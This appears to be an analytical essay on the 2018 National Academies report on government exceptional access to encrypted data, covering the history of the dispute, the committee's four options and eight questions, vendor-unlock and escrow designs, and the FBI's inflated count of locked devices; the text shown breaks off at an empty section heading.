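# The 2018 National Academies Report "Decrypting the Encryption Debate" and Its Use in AI Policy

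## The encryption dispute and how the report was made

The National Academies' *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018) is a study of how governments might read the encrypted contents of phones and messages, and of the drawbacks of each method. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are private, nonprofit institutions that advise the United States on technical questions under a congressional charter of 1863. A committee of 14 people, chaired by Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, wrote the study, and the Academies released it on 15 February 2018. Police and prosecutors had been asking for reliable access to encrypted data, and many computer security experts had answered that any means of providing it would also help criminals and foreign spies. The committee surveyed the options and listed eight questions to ask of any proposal, but took no position on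 whether the law should require companies to give investigators access.

The dispute began in the early 1990s and continues today. In *Security Is Not Enough*, Monteiro (2026) describes an active line of cryptography research that aims to give governments access to encrypted data without weakening security for everyone else, and argues that the dispute is about more than security.

### Encryption, keys and exceptional access

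Encryption turns a readable message, the plaintext, into ciphertext, a scrambled version that reveals little or nothing about the original. A scheme needs three algorithms. One generates keys, another uses a key to turn plaintext into ciphertext, and the third uses a key to turn ciphertext back into plaintext. In the most widely used schemes, only the key is secret. The algorithms are public, and experts spend years trying to break a candidate before a standards body adopts it.

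The National Academies committee explained the two main kinds of encryption by comparing them to locked boxes. In symmetric encryption, the same secret key locks and opens the box, so sender and recipient must both have it. In public-key encryption, the box locks by itself when the lid closes. Anyone can put a message inside and shut it, but only the holder of the private key can open it. Real systems often use public-key encryption to deliver a symmetric key and symmetric encryption for the bulk of the data.

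Unlike a physical box, which a burglar can pry open, a sound encryption scheme forces an attacker without the key to try possible keys until one works. A 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, about 72 quadrillion, and each additional bit doubles the number, so an 80-bit key has about 17 million times as many. With a long enough key and careful engineering, the search is infeasible. The attacker must then steal or guess the key, capture the plaintext before encryption or after decryption, or find a flaw in the software. When a court authorizes investigators to exploit existing flaws, the practice is usually called lawful hacking.

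Whether investigators can read an encrypted message depends on who holds the keys. For a long time service providers held them, and agencies could use a court order or subpoena to get readable messages from the provider. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient hold the keys. Even when the order is valid and the provider is willing to comply, it can hand over only ciphertext, which investigators cannot read. A locked phone poses the same problem if its maker has kept no means of unlocking it.

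The proposed remedy is exceptional access, a built-in way for an authorized third party, usually a government, to obtain the plaintext. The committee took the term from a 1996 Academies report, which used "exceptional" as the opposite of "routine". As used there, the term also covers an employer who opens a file that an employee encrypted, or a user who recovers data after losing a key. Hardly anyone objects to those uses. The dispute is about government access and systems that would build it into everyone's phone or messaging service.

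The National Academies' *Security Risks of Architectures for Enabling Government Access to Plaintext* records a June 2016 workshop session in which Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, explained the engineering difficulty of exceptional access. Such access in effect adds another end point to a system whose safety depends on having only two. Somebody must hold a secret that opens the data, be able to deliver it on request, and guard it more or less forever. Blaze granted that people had already built such access into certain applications with acceptable drawbacks. He objected to building it generally, across thousands of products and against adversaries that include foreign states.

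The 2018 committee accepted the core of both this argument and the police's. It wrote that adding exceptional access necessarily weakens security to some degree, and that leaving it out necessarily hampers investigations to some degree. This concession matters because participants on each side had often talked as though their own preference had no drawbacks. It does not settle how large either loss is.

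### From Clipper to San Bernardino

Blaze dated the first round of the dispute to 1992, when AT&T released the TSD-3600, a telephone for the general public that encrypted calls with a 56-bit key. It was expensive and sold poorly, but officials feared that phones like it would end wiretapping. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, designed the Clipper chip to replace the phone's encryption chip. The Clipper chip used a stronger, 80-bit algorithm and added key escrow, meaning the government kept a copy of the key for authorized use.

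*Encryption policy for the global information infrastructure*, a scholarly chapter on the policy of the period, describes how a wiretap would have worked. Investigators with legal authorization would fax a notification to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and a division of the Treasury, and each would release half of a key. The investigators could then combine the halves to obtain the key of the chip in the suspect's phone and decrypt the call. The government encouraged companies to use the standard but did not compel them.

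AT&T put the chip in every TSD-3600 and recalled phones it had already sold. Then Blaze, an AT&T researcher at the time, found flaws that let a user keep the encryption and bypass the escrow. By Blaze's account, these flaws were fixable, and other problems did more to sink the project. Clipper required costly, tamper-resistant hardware with a classified algorithm to do something that cheap software could do. It also created a central database of keys that would attract attackers, even though it was divided between two agencies. Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* also cites opposition from civil liberties groups and low adoption, and says the program ended in 1996. The government had more success with telephone wiretaps. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption and the "Going Dark" Debate* (2016) notes that the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act,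 passed in 1994, made carriers build access for wiretaps into their digital networks. Congress left internet encryption out of the law.

Meanwhile, in a law of November 1993, Congress had required the Secretary of Defense to request a study from the National Research Council, then the Academies' operating arm. The Council's 16-member committee met seven times and produced *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Its brief explicitly included making recommendations.

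The National Academies' 1996 committee opposed any legal ban on making, selling or using any form of encryption within the country. It recommended that the government relax export controls gradually without abolishing them. It considered aggressive promotion of escrow "not appropriate at this time" because nobody had experience running it on a large scale or had shown that it would solve the most serious problems facing the police. Escrow might also distort the market for new information services, and the market's reaction was hard to predict.

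Although the committee advised against pushing escrow on the public in 1996, it wanted the government to try escrow for its own uses to find out whether it could work. The government could then build on that experience if encrypted communications ever became a serious obstacle to law enforcement. The committee also proposed faster export approval for stronger products when the buyer was an approved company willing to hand over decrypted information on a lawful request. It asked Congress to consider criminal penalties for using encrypted communications with intent to commit a federal crime.

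Later accounts have stated the 1996 conclusion more strongly. On the day the 2018 study appeared, New America's *National Academies Report on Encryption Should Pave the Way to Move Past* (2018) said that the Academies had found in 1996 that the dangers of any method for retaining access to plaintext would "far outweigh" the benefits. New America is a think tank whose Open Technology Institute campaigns against access mandates. The executive summary of the 1996 report has no such finding. The committee judged that the advantages of more widespread cryptography outweigh the disadvantages "on balance", which is a weaker claim and concerns the spread of cryptography rather than methods of access. The committee also thought some form of access was worth testing.

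In a footnote, the 2018 committee mentioned its predecessor's 1996 recommendation to implement and test an exceptional access system at scale, and noted that nobody had ever done so. The footnote's wording is a little firmer than that of the 1996 executive summary, which asked the government to "explore" escrow. The lack of operating experience, a main reason for caution in 1996, remained two decades later.

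The second round began after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about US surveillance. Vendors wanted to distance themselves from the government's programs, and Apple and Google announced stronger encryption in their products. In October 2014 James Comey, then director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), gave a speech at Brookings that popularized the phrase "going dark". Comey argued that investigators had the legal authority to intercept and read communications but often lacked the technical ability.

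Some people who knew surveillance well disagreed. In 2015 Peter Swire, a law professor at Georgia Tech, pointed out that investigators had gained location data, records of people's contacts, and databases that amount to dossiers on private lives. Mike McConnell, a former NSA director, said the agency was collecting signals intelligence better than ever, even though the government had lost the fight over escrow. The National Academies committee found that both views could be right, because as the total amount of data grows, investigators can get more relevant data than ever while the amount they can't get is also larger than ever. That seems right, so neither a count of locked phones nor a list of new data sources can settle the argument.

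In July 2015 a group of cryptography and security specialists, many of whom had written a 1997 study on the same subject, published *Keys Under Doormats*. They concluded that requiring exceptional access would do more damage than it would have 20 years earlier, and would probably introduce security flaws that are hard to foresee and detect. Blaze, a co-author, said at the 2016 workshop that most encryption fails in the engineering around the mathematics, either in the way programmers build it into an application or in the application itself, and that exceptional access makes this engineering more complicated. He added that it also creates stores of secrets that attract attackers, and that people who care enough can still evade it by encrypting their messages separately first. This argument applies to access systems in general, and Blaze conceded that it is hard to say how large the risk is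 without a specific system to assess.

The dispute became famous in February 2016, when the FBI could not get into the iPhone of Syed Farook, a dead terrorist in the San Bernardino case. A court ordered Apple to help, and Apple resisted. The FBI then got into the phone by a different method, according to an encryption working group of the House Judiciary Committee. Brookings warned at the time that access to one iPhone had resolved nothing. By then, Senators Dianne Feinstein and Richard Burr had drafted a bill to require access by law, whereas Clipper had relied on encouragement.

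### How the committee worked

The project predated the San Bernardino court fight, although the National Academies' press release, *New Report Proposes Framework for Policymakers to Address Debate Over Encryption* (2018), presents the study against that background. The Hewlett Foundation's grant record, *National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine*, shows an award of $246,272 on 6 October 2015. The foundation reasoned that nobody had rigorously compared the risks and benefits of the rival positions, and that people kept mixing technical arguments with non-technical ones. The MacArthur Foundation's grant record, *National Academies*, lists $150,000 in the same year. The third funder was the National Science Foundation, a federal agency.

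FCW's *Inconclusive encryption report straddles ongoing policy debate* (2018), an article in a trade publication on government technology, reports instead that Congress charged the Academies with the study in 2015. The evidence is against this. The study's front matter, the press release and the two foundations' grant records do not mention a request from Congress. Neither does CPS-VO's *Identifying Research Approaches, Technologies, Options, and Tradeoffs for Encrypted Communications Access*, an archived project record that runs from September 2015 to August 2017. The National Academies' project page lists only the National Science Foundation and private nonprofits as sponsors. Congress did order the 1996 study, which the Defense and Commerce departments paid for, so FCW may have confused the two.

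Under its statement of task, the committee was to describe possible access mechanisms and other ways to get the same information. It was also to look for ways to measure or otherwise characterize the risks, so that policymakers could weigh them against the benefits to law enforcement and intelligence. The committee would "not seek to answer the question" of whether the government should require such mechanisms. Cate told FCW that the funders had made it a condition that the report contain no specific recommendations.

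The biographies in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement and Intelligence Access to Plaintext Information* show how the Academies filled the seats:

- Dan Boneh, Shafi Goldwasser and Seny Kamara are academic cryptographers.
- Frederick Chang and Susan Landau are professors who work on cybersecurity, Landau with an emphasis on policy.
- Scott Charney of Microsoft, David Hoffman of Intel and Peter Weinberger of Google came from technology companies, as did Steven Lipner, who had recently retired from Microsoft.
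- Cate, David Kris, Harvey Rishikof and Kate Martin are lawyers. Martin had spent more than 20 years running a civil liberties organization.
- Richard Littlehale was a special agent in charge at the Tennessee Bureau of Investigation.

Littlehale was the only serving investigator on the committee, but other members had worked in law enforcement or national security, which somewhat offsets any appearance of a tilt against the police. Charney had led the Justice Department's computer crime section and Kris its National Security Division, Chang had been director of research at the NSA, and Rishikof had been legal counsel to the FBI's deputy director.

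Eight of the 14 committee members had already worked on the workshop at which Blaze spoke or on its proceedings. Cate, Boneh, Chang and Landau helped plan the workshop, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence paid for. Goldwasser, Kris, Littlehale and Martin reviewed a draft of the proceedings, *Exploring Encryption and Potential Mechanisms for Authorized Government Access to Plaintext* (Johnson, Grumbling and Eisenberg, 2016), which cover the whole event.

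According to the press release, the study took 18 months, so it began around August 2016, shortly after the workshop. The committee met four times in person, heard briefings from government, industry and academic experts, and did the rest of its work by conference call and email. Its report gives more space to the needs of law enforcement than to those of intelligence agencies, because police officials had openly pressed for exceptional access and intelligence officials had not. Cate acknowledges in the preface that the process was "at times" challenging and required members to understand views they did not share.

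Sixteen outside reviewers then read a draft in confidence, including Swire; Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; Kevin Bankston, the director of New America's Open Technology Institute; and staff from two district attorneys' offices in New York State. Robert Sproull of the University of Massachusetts, Amherst, made sure that the committee considered their comments. The Academies did not show the reviewers the final text or ask them to endorse its conclusions.

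## The four options and the eight questions, applied to unlocking phones

The National Academies committee grouped possible government responses to encrypted data into four options. A government could pass no law on encryption, give investigators more resources, require vendors to provide access by a method the vendors choose, or require one particular method. Giving investigators more resources is compatible with any of the other three.

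### The four options

Even with no new law, investigators have several options. Police can learn to seize a phone while it is unlocked, or watch a suspect type the passcode. Courts generally let them compel a fingerprint, which resembles handing over the key to a safe, but the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination usually covers disclosing a passcode, which is more like revealing the combination. Investigators can also ask cloud companies for backups, or work from metadata, which records who communicated with whom, when and where. The law is unsettled on whether a court can make a vendor help. The San Bernardino order against Apple relied on the All Writs Act, a general statute on court orders, but a federal magistrate judge in Brooklyn refused the government a similar order the same month.

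*Encryption Workarounds* (2018), by Orin Kerr and Bruce Schneier, lists six ways around encryption. They include methods any attacker might use, such as guessing the key, as well as compelling someone to give up the key and finding another copy of the data. None of these depends on a vendor building access into its product.

Extra resources could make a large difference to lawful hacking, or exploiting flaws, but it is expensive. The FBI reportedly paid around $1 million for a way into the San Bernardino iPhone, a price that makes sense for one phone but not for thousands. A vendor that learns of a flaw will also fix it. At the 2016 workshop, as Johnson and colleagues record, Richard Littlehale asked whether a government that spends $5 million finding a flaw must tell the software's maker, and then spend another $5 million finding a flaw in the patch. If the government keeps the flaw secret,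 every user stays exposed, and thieves may get the tool. The National Academies committee thought that hacking might well not scale to the number of investigations or be feasible for every agency. Matt Blaze said at the workshop that police will need it in any case, since some targets will evade any built-in access. That seems right, so a mandate for built-in access would reduce the need for lawful hacking without ending it.

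The two kinds of mandate differ in who designs the access. Under an open mandate, Congress would require vendors to be able to comply with warrants for plaintext but leave the engineering to them. Vendors could choose methods that suit their products, but investigators would have to learn many procedures. Investigators would face some of this variety anyway, because the United States cannot regulate software that foreigners write abroad. Under a single-method mandate, every vendor would build the same thing, such as a particular form of key escrow. Police would get a repeatable and dependable tool, but one exploitable flaw would endanger every product.

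Suppose ten vendors have equal shares of the market, and any access design has a 1 percent chance of failing badly in a given year. If all ten share one design, there is a 1 percent chance that every phone is exposed. If they use ten independent designs, there is almost a 10 percent chance that at least one vendor's phones are exposed, but practically no chance that all of them are. The average number of exposed phones is the same in both cases. The case against a single method therefore depends on one total failure doing more harm than ten partial ones, which is plausible for something as widely used as phones. But experts could examine one design more thoroughly than ten, and so lower its chance of failing.

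If Congress left the method open, it would still have to decide which companies the law covers, what happens to phones already in use, how hard it must be for users to disable the access, and what to do about phones that foreign visitors bring in. The committee declined to explore criminal penalties for using encryption in a crime, which its 1996 predecessor had asked Congress to consider. Many phones now encrypt by default, so a criminal would have to take deliberate steps to avoid the extra penalty.

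### The eight questions

The National Academies committee meant its questions to apply to laws, spending decisions and particular technologies. Each one begins "To what extent", so the answers are matters of degree. In short form, they are:

1. Effectiveness. Will the approach give investigators plaintext at or near the scale, speed and reliability that its proponents seek? Does it work at all, how much access does the purpose require, does the approach deliver that much, and for how long as technology changes?
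2. Security. How will it affect the security of the data or device in question, and cybersecurity more broadly? If someone steals the means of access, can anyone detect the theft and cancel the stolen credentials, and how much abuse could follow?
3. Privacy, civil liberties and human rights "of targeted individuals and others". Can investigators get only what a court has authorized? Could the approach enable unauthorized surveillance, discourage free speech, or sweep in people who are not targets?
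4. Commerce, competitiveness and innovation. Can US companies still sell their products abroad as secure, and can researchers and companies still develop new ones?
5. Financial costs. How large are they, counting lost customers and products that never appear, and who pays?
6. Existing law and other government priorities. Is the approach constitutional, does it depend on unsettled law, and does it conflict with other aims, such as support for democracy movements abroad?
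7. The international context. How will other countries' laws and products affect the approach, and how will it affect other countries, foreign users and Americans who travel?
8. Evaluation and oversight. Can auditors detect misuse, unintended effects of authorized use, and a decline in effectiveness?

In the prepublication copy, question 3 ended with "individuals and groups". The final wording fits the sub-questions better, since many of them concern people who are not targets.

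The committee also warned that the questions are harder to answer for a vague proposal than for a specific one, and sometimes impossible. Vendor unlock is specific enough to try the questions on.

### How vendor unlock would work

In vendor unlock, a phone's maker, or vendor, keeps the ability to open it. As the National Academies committee describes the process, police who cannot open a phone obtain a legal order and send it to the vendor with a request that identifies the device. The vendor checks that the request really comes from a law enforcement agency and that the court documents are genuine. It then makes an unlock token, a code for that one phone, by combining its own secret signing key with a key it created and stored for that device. The vendor either uses the token to open the phone or gives the token to the police.

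A simpler version would use one master key for all of a vendor's phones, or for all phones of one model. The committee called that the riskiest version, because one stolen key could expose the most phones.

The design also determines what happens when the phone is unlocked. Anyone who unlocks it the way its owner does can reach the owner's remote accounts as well as the data on the phone. At least one proposal would therefore freeze the phone as it unlocks. Investigators could read the stored data but not use the phone to log in anywhere, and an owner who got the phone back would see that someone had unlocked it.

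### The eight questions put to vendor unlock

Most of the answers for vendor unlock come from the committee's chapters, and the rest are inferences from how the scheme would work. The committee did not publish a set of answers itself.

Vendor unlock would work mainly against people who keep their phones' default settings. It would give police the data stored on a phone, but not messages the phone no longer holds or data encrypted separately by an app, and the committee counted dozens of apps with their own encryption. Suspects could also install an altered operating system that ignores unlock codes, keep using an old phone, or split a file between two devices. The committee called a scheme meant to beat a skillful adversary "impractical". Yet most people accept default settings, and police still search houses even though some criminals hide things well. At the workshop, Littlehale likewise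 asked participants not to underestimate the misery caused by criminals who are "dumb" or "smart but lazy".

The committee gave no estimate of how quickly vendors would respond to requests or how long the scheme would stay useful. Access would presumably start low, because phones already sold would lack the mechanism, and rise as people replaced them. It could then fall if more apps encrypted their own data.

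The committee went into most detail on security. Supporters of vendor unlock point out that vendors already guard the key that signs software updates, and argue that they could guard an unlock key in the same way. The committee found an important difference. A thief who steals an update key still has to write malicious software that works on the target, which takes considerable skill, whereas a stolen unlock key lets the thief open a phone as soon as they get hold of it, perhaps at a border crossing or while its owner is in a meeting where phones are not allowed. The danger is greater if the key also works on a copy of the phone's memory, because the owner then gets the phone back with no sign of tampering.

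The unlock key would also be used far more often than an update key, which a small group of highly trusted people uses only occasionally. The committee thought tens of thousands of unlock requests a year was a reasonable guess for the United States, with each vendor receiving thousands to tens of thousands, depending on its market share. It put the rate of use at "perhaps several times per day", which fits only the bottom of the vendor range, because 20,000 requests a year is about 55 a day. With more requests, more employees may be able to release a code, which would increase the risk that one of them is corrupt or careless.

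A mechanism that sits in hardware and works only on a phone in the requester's possession avoids some of this risk, because nobody can attack it remotely. Canceling a stolen key is harder, and the committee did not work out how a vendor would do it. A vendor could presumably replace the key through a software update, but the committee notes that well-designed phones install updates only when unlocked. If so, a locked phone already in a thief's hands would stay vulnerable.

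As for broader cybersecurity, critics fear that people who associate unlocking with software updates will stop installing updates. The committee advised advocates to stop comparing the two and not to ask vendors to subvert the update process. At the workshop, Susan Landau added that many people use a phone to prove their identity to other systems, and that a phone is less secure for this purpose if others can open it more easily.

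The privacy of the person under investigation depends on whether the court order's limits hold in practice. An order may cover only the data on the phone, but an ordinary unlock also opens email and other accounts. Freezing the phone would enforce the limit technically. For everyone else, mass surveillance from a distance is ruled out because unlocking requires physical possession of the phone. But a phone also holds messages from its owner's friends and relatives, so vendor unlock would need rules on how those messages are used. The committee proposed no such rules for the scheme, and the need for them is an inference from question 3.

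The commercial burden would fall most heavily on small vendors, which would probably have to hire a trusted third party to check court documents. Congress could exempt them, but the committee thought this would be only partly effective. A small company can grow quickly, so it would have to design for access from the start, taking on the expense and the security risk before the law applied to it.

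The committee listed the kinds of financial cost (research, redesign, protecting the mechanism and answering requests) but gave no amounts. It noted that the government paid only part of industry's costs under the 1994 wiretap law. Unless Congress covered a larger share this time, vendors would presumably pay most of the costs and pass some of them on to buyers.

The committee did not assess vendor unlock against existing law, but its chapter on legal tools provides some basis for a guess. A statute requiring vendor unlock would settle whether vendors have to help, which the All Writs Act leaves open. It would also avoid much of the Fifth Amendment problem, because the vendor could open the phone without the suspect disclosing anything. It would still conflict with other priorities, because protesters under authoritarian governments rely on encryption and the United States has, at least historically,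 supported democracy movements.

The National Academies committee expected a US mandate to encourage other governments to demand access too. Foreign vendors might then be able to open American executives' phones, although a design that requires physical possession of the phone would reduce that danger. Foreign customers might avoid US products, and criminals could buy phones in other countries. The committee cited a 2016 survey that found 846 encryption products, 545 of them (64 percent) from outside the United States, but the committee cautioned that not all of these products are complete, secure or easy to use. The survey covered encryption products in general, so it is better evidence that suspects could find another app than that buyers would abandon American phones.

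The committee said little about oversight of vendor unlock in particular. One advantage for oversight is that every legitimate request passes through the vendor, so an auditor could compare the vendor's record of tokens with the court orders. The audit would catch careless or dishonest employees more reliably than foreign spies, because tokens made elsewhere with a stolen key would not be in that record.

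### The proposals before the committee

Three people presented designs to the committee, according to the National Academies prepublication copy:

- Ernie Brickell, formerly chief security architect at Intel, described protected partitions in future processors. These could give police access to phones in their possession, allow remote access, or supply apps with escrowed encryption while a set of "allowed" apps used encryption without escrow.
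- Ray Ozzie, formerly chief technical officer at Microsoft, argued that a user who trusts a vendor to update software should be able to trust it with keys for exceptional access. Ozzie proposed this for unlocking phones, and also gave the committee material on extending it to messaging.
- Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, would store the unlock key in the phone's hardware. Police would need physical possession, and a "proof-of-effort" lock would make them wait before the phone opened.

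Butler Lampson of Microsoft presented a fourth design at the 2016 workshop, which addresses the danger of keeping a valuable secret in one place. A device's encryption key is itself encrypted with other keys, and trusted organizations called escrow agents hold what is needed to decrypt it. The escrowed key is split into *n* pieces, and it takes any *k* of them to unlock the data.

In a three-of-five scheme, five agents hold one share each. Any three can recover the key, while two together learn nothing. A standard way to do this, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, treats the key as a number *s* and picks a random curve of the form *s* + *ax* + *bx*². Each agent gets one point on the curve. Three points determine the curve, and therefore *s*. With only two points, there is a matching curve for every possible value of *s*, so the two agents are no closer to the key. (Real systems use modular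 arithmetic, which makes this exact.)

The gain in security can be large. Suppose attackers have a 10 percent chance of breaking into any one agent. If the break-ins are independent, the chance of getting at least three of the five shares is about 0.9 percent. But Johnson and colleagues report that Matt Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, thought the agents' systems would almost certainly share some software. That undercuts the assumption of independence. If all five systems had the same flaw, attackers who could exploit it at one agent could exploit it at the others, and the chance would move back toward 10 percent.

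Other participants worried about how often the agents would have to act. The people who hold pieces of the internet's root signing key for domain names keep them offline and meet in person to use them. That is too slow and expensive for police requests, so Brian LaMacchia, a cryptographer at Microsoft, expected that an access system would have to be online, where it is easier to attack. Daniel Kahn Gillmor added that anyone who misuses a signing key has to send the victim a signature, which leaves evidence, whereas a thief can use a decryption key in secret.

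Lampson conceded that the scheme depends on devices having the right sealing keys, because an attacker who substitutes other keys gains access, and on the agents and their computers being trustworthy. Lampson still considered the added risk minor compared with the existing state of computer security, and suggested it would be smaller if the sealed key stayed on the phone, since an attacker would then need the phone as well as *k* agents.

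The committee reached no conclusion about the merits of these designs. None of the proposals presented to it was detailed enough for a technical evaluation, and the committee was not in a position to do such intensive work. The National Academies summary explains that this was not the committee's assignment either, although the committee used the three presentations to develop and test its questions. The committee held that any such scheme needs testing at a realistic scale, in addition to the usual expert scrutiny, before anyone deploys it.

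### What the answers add up to

Answering the eight questions produces a list of effects for each option. Vendor unlock would give investigators useful access to the phones of people who keep the default settings, but little access to the data of careful criminals. It would also create a new secret that is valuable to thieves, burden small companies, and cause uncertain losses abroad. The National Academies committee did not weight the questions, set thresholds or provide a way to compute a score. It came closest to a pass-or-fail test when it wrote that an approach probably deserves no further consideration if nobody can show that it works, and that any law must be constitutional. Otherwise, a flaw does not necessarily rule an option out.

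Such a profile can still settle some choices between versions of the same scheme. Requiring physical possession of the phone makes vendor unlock much safer and barely hinders the police, who already have the phone. Whether to freeze the phone is harder to decide, because freezing protects privacy and exposes misuse but also keeps investigators out of remote accounts that a court might have let them search. Choosing between vendor unlock and more money for lawful hacking is harder still, because each is better on some questions, so a prosecutor and a security engineer who agreed on all eight answers could still disagree about which to choose.

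## The missing numbers and the missing verdict

A legislator deciding whether to require exceptional access would want to know how many investigations fail because of encryption and how much danger an access mechanism would add. The National Academies committee had no reliable figure for either. It could say only that access weakens security to some degree and that investigators lose some evidence without it, which it called the fundamental trade-off.

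### Why the trade-off has no numbers

The probability that an access mechanism fails badly may be low, but one failure can expose many or all of a product's users. Nobody can say how low the probability is. Computer scientists have no good way to measure how secure a system is, so they can't measure how much one added feature changes its security.

Without access, some investigations take longer or cost more, and others fail because investigators can't get crucial evidence. To count the failures, police would have to make subjective judgments about what each locked phone would have revealed, and state and local agencies have no common system for reporting those judgments. The committee also had to guess how people would behave, and would say only that the share of criminals who would evade a mandate and the share of foreign customers who would stop buying American products each lie somewhere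 between 0 and 100 percent.

The yearly benefit of a phone-unlocking mandate is roughly the number of locked phones, times the share that would change the outcome of a case if unlocked, times the value of a changed outcome. The yearly harm is roughly the added chance of a serious failure times the damage it would do. Of these five quantities, there were data only on the number of locked phones.

### What the counts show

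James Baker, then the FBI's general counsel, gave the National Academies committee the most detailed count of locked devices in November 2016. In fiscal year 2016, the FBI's forensic laboratories examined 6,814 mobile devices and found that 2,095 were locked with passcodes. They unlocked 1,210 of these and failed to unlock 885, or 42 percent of the locked devices and 13 percent of all devices examined.

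Encryption turned up much less often in wiretaps. Judges authorized 3,168 state and federal wiretaps in 2016. Investigators encountered encryption in 125 of these, or 4 percent, and could not read the messages in 101. These figures probably understate the problem, because investigators who know that a suspect uses an encrypted app may never ask for a wiretap. The official count may also be incomplete, since reports from phone and internet companies suggest that the true number of wiretaps was more than twice as high.

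Neither count shows how many investigations failed. Baker's figures did not cover the type of crime or whether investigators solved the case some other way. Several of the 885 devices may have belonged to one suspect, and some may have held nothing useful, while a single phone could have held the only evidence of a murder. The Manhattan District Attorney's Office reported that 10 percent of its 423 inaccessible Apple devices, or about 42, concerned homicides or attempted murders, but that figure does not include the outcomes of the cases. The committee also listed cases that investigators said they could not solve, including homicides in Massachusetts, Missouri and New Jersey. These are evidence that some investigations failed, but they do not establish how many.

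### The FBI's overcount

In October 2017, Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said that the FBI had been unable to open about 7,500 devices over the previous year. The National Academies committee repeated this figure, which should have looked odd because the FBI's laboratories examined only 6,814 devices, locked and unlocked, in all of fiscal 2016. Both numbers appear in the same paragraph of the committee's report. The FBI might have received far more devices in 2017, but the committee did not comment on the increase.

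The FBI withdrew its fiscal 2017 total of about 7,775 uncracked devices in May 2018, three months after the committee's report came out. WLRN (2018) quoted the bureau's explanation that a method introduced in April 2016 drew on three separate databases and counted some devices more than once. Officials gave no corrected total, according to *FBI overstated encryption problem with cell phones* (2018), but the Washington Post put it between 1,000 and 2,000. The Justice Department also edited a speech by the attorney general, replacing the number with asterisks and adding a footnote that the correct one "will be substantially lower". Techdirt's *DOJ, FBI Issuing Corrections To Statements, Testimony Containing Bogus Uncracked Device Numbers* (2018) reproduces the edited version.

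*Why Jimmy Can't Count* (Pfefferkorn, 2018) put the likely total at around 1,200 and cited a Forbes report that a contractor had also counted encrypted apps and files as devices. Pfefferkorn, a Stanford lawyer who opposes access mandates, was willing to attribute the error to incompetence, but suspected that people who wanted a large number had not checked it carefully. The FBI had used the inflated number to support a budget request for $21.6 million.

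The committee had concluded that the data "strongly suggest" a "serious and growing" effect on the ability of police to collect plaintext. The overcount most weakens the claim that the effect was growing. A rise from 885 devices to 7,500 in one year is more than eightfold, whereas a rise from 885 to 1,200 is about a third. The faulty method also began halfway through fiscal 2016, so the figure of 885 may be unreliable too. But the committee had other evidence of growth. In Manhattan, the number of locked phones had risen steadily since 2014, and in the first ten months of 2017 they made up 702 of the 1,283 phones that the district attorney's office received. The Justice Department also surveyed more than 1,000 people who work on child exploitation cases, and over 30 percent said that offenders' use of encryption had increased significantly.

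"Serious" was the less well supported word from the start, because the committee admitted that its figures did not show how often encryption seriously hinders a case. After the correction, the evidence still shows that investigators were encountering encryption more often, but the effect on results is unknown. Nextgov's *FBI Stands Firm on ‘Going Dark’ Problem While Acknowledging Inflated Data* (2018) describes how the FBI stood by its warnings. The FBI was entitled to do so, since 1,200 phones a year could still matter a great deal. In the crude calculation above, though, replacing 7,775 with 1,200 cuts the benefit of a mandate by a factor of more than six.

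### A report without a verdict

The Academies' committee gave no verdict because its funders had ruled out specific recommendations, not because it lacked data. According to Nextgov's *No Easy Answers, Just More Questions in Major Encryption Report*, two House committees advised in December 2016 against requiring any technical change that would weaken encryption. They presumably had no better figures.

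Fred Cate, the committee's chair, told FCW that this was frustrating at first but turned out to be useful. He argued that the sides in the encryption dispute rarely agree on the facts or even the vocabulary, so assembling facts that such a varied group could all endorse was a necessary step.

The National Academies committee's treatment of the phrase "strong encryption" supports the point about vocabulary. When the government limited exports to 40-bit keys, a 56-bit key counted as strong. Later, some people used the phrase only for encryption that gives governments no access, while others would also apply it to a system with well-engineered access. If strong encryption means no government access, "exceptional access weakens strong encryption" is true by definition. The committee dropped the word "strong" and defined encryption by how hard it is for unauthorized people to get at the plaintext.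 The agreed facts were less reliable. The committee attributed the 7,500 figure to Rosenstein without vouching for it, but counted it among the data that supported its conclusion.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had briefed the committee, objected to the report the day after publication. It argued that all four options, even passing no law, treat the government's wish for plaintext as the goal and everything else as a drawback. In EFF's view, the report therefore conflates whether to require access with how to provide it, when whether to require it "is the question". EFF also complained that civil liberties got only three pages out of nearly a hundred, and that the committee ignored the rights of programmers, whose code American courts have treated as speech.

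EFF is right about the options, which the committee describes as options for governments that seek access to plaintext. But it overstates its case when it says the committee discussed encryption by default only as a help to criminals. The committee also wrote that default encryption protects the data on lost and stolen phones. And most of the eight questions concern possible harms, so a legislator who works through them has to consider whether access is worth having. EFF had itself told the committee that a mandate would help investigators in certain cases. EFF and the committee accepted much the same trade-off, but EFF wanted the committee to say whether the benefits of access outweighed the harms.

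New America welcomed the questions. Its policy counsel, Robyn Greene, said that after three years of debating them, the only appropriate answer was to adopt no policy that would weaken or limit access to encryption. New America's press release lists four of the eight questions but doesn't work through any of them. The organization had held the same position before the report existed, so its reaction isn't evidence that considering the questions leads to that conclusion.

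That reading and the opposite one are both consistent with the framework. Suppose two people agree that a scheme scores +3 for investigations and −2 for security. If the first weighs the two equally, the total is +1 and the scheme passes, but if the second counts security double, the total is −1 and it fails. Both have used the committee's questions correctly, because the committee supplied no weights.

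The burden of proof can also decide the outcome in place of weights, because with so little data, whichever side has to prove its case loses. Sharon Bradford Franklin, another New America official, said that the government should make sure it can answer the questions before it adopts any policy that might limit strong encryption. The committee had just explained that nobody could answer several of them with any precision, so a strict version of Franklin's rule would block every mandate. If the same rule applied to passing no law, it would block that option too, since nobody can say how many crimes go unsolved as a result.

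### Salt Typhoon and the order to Apple

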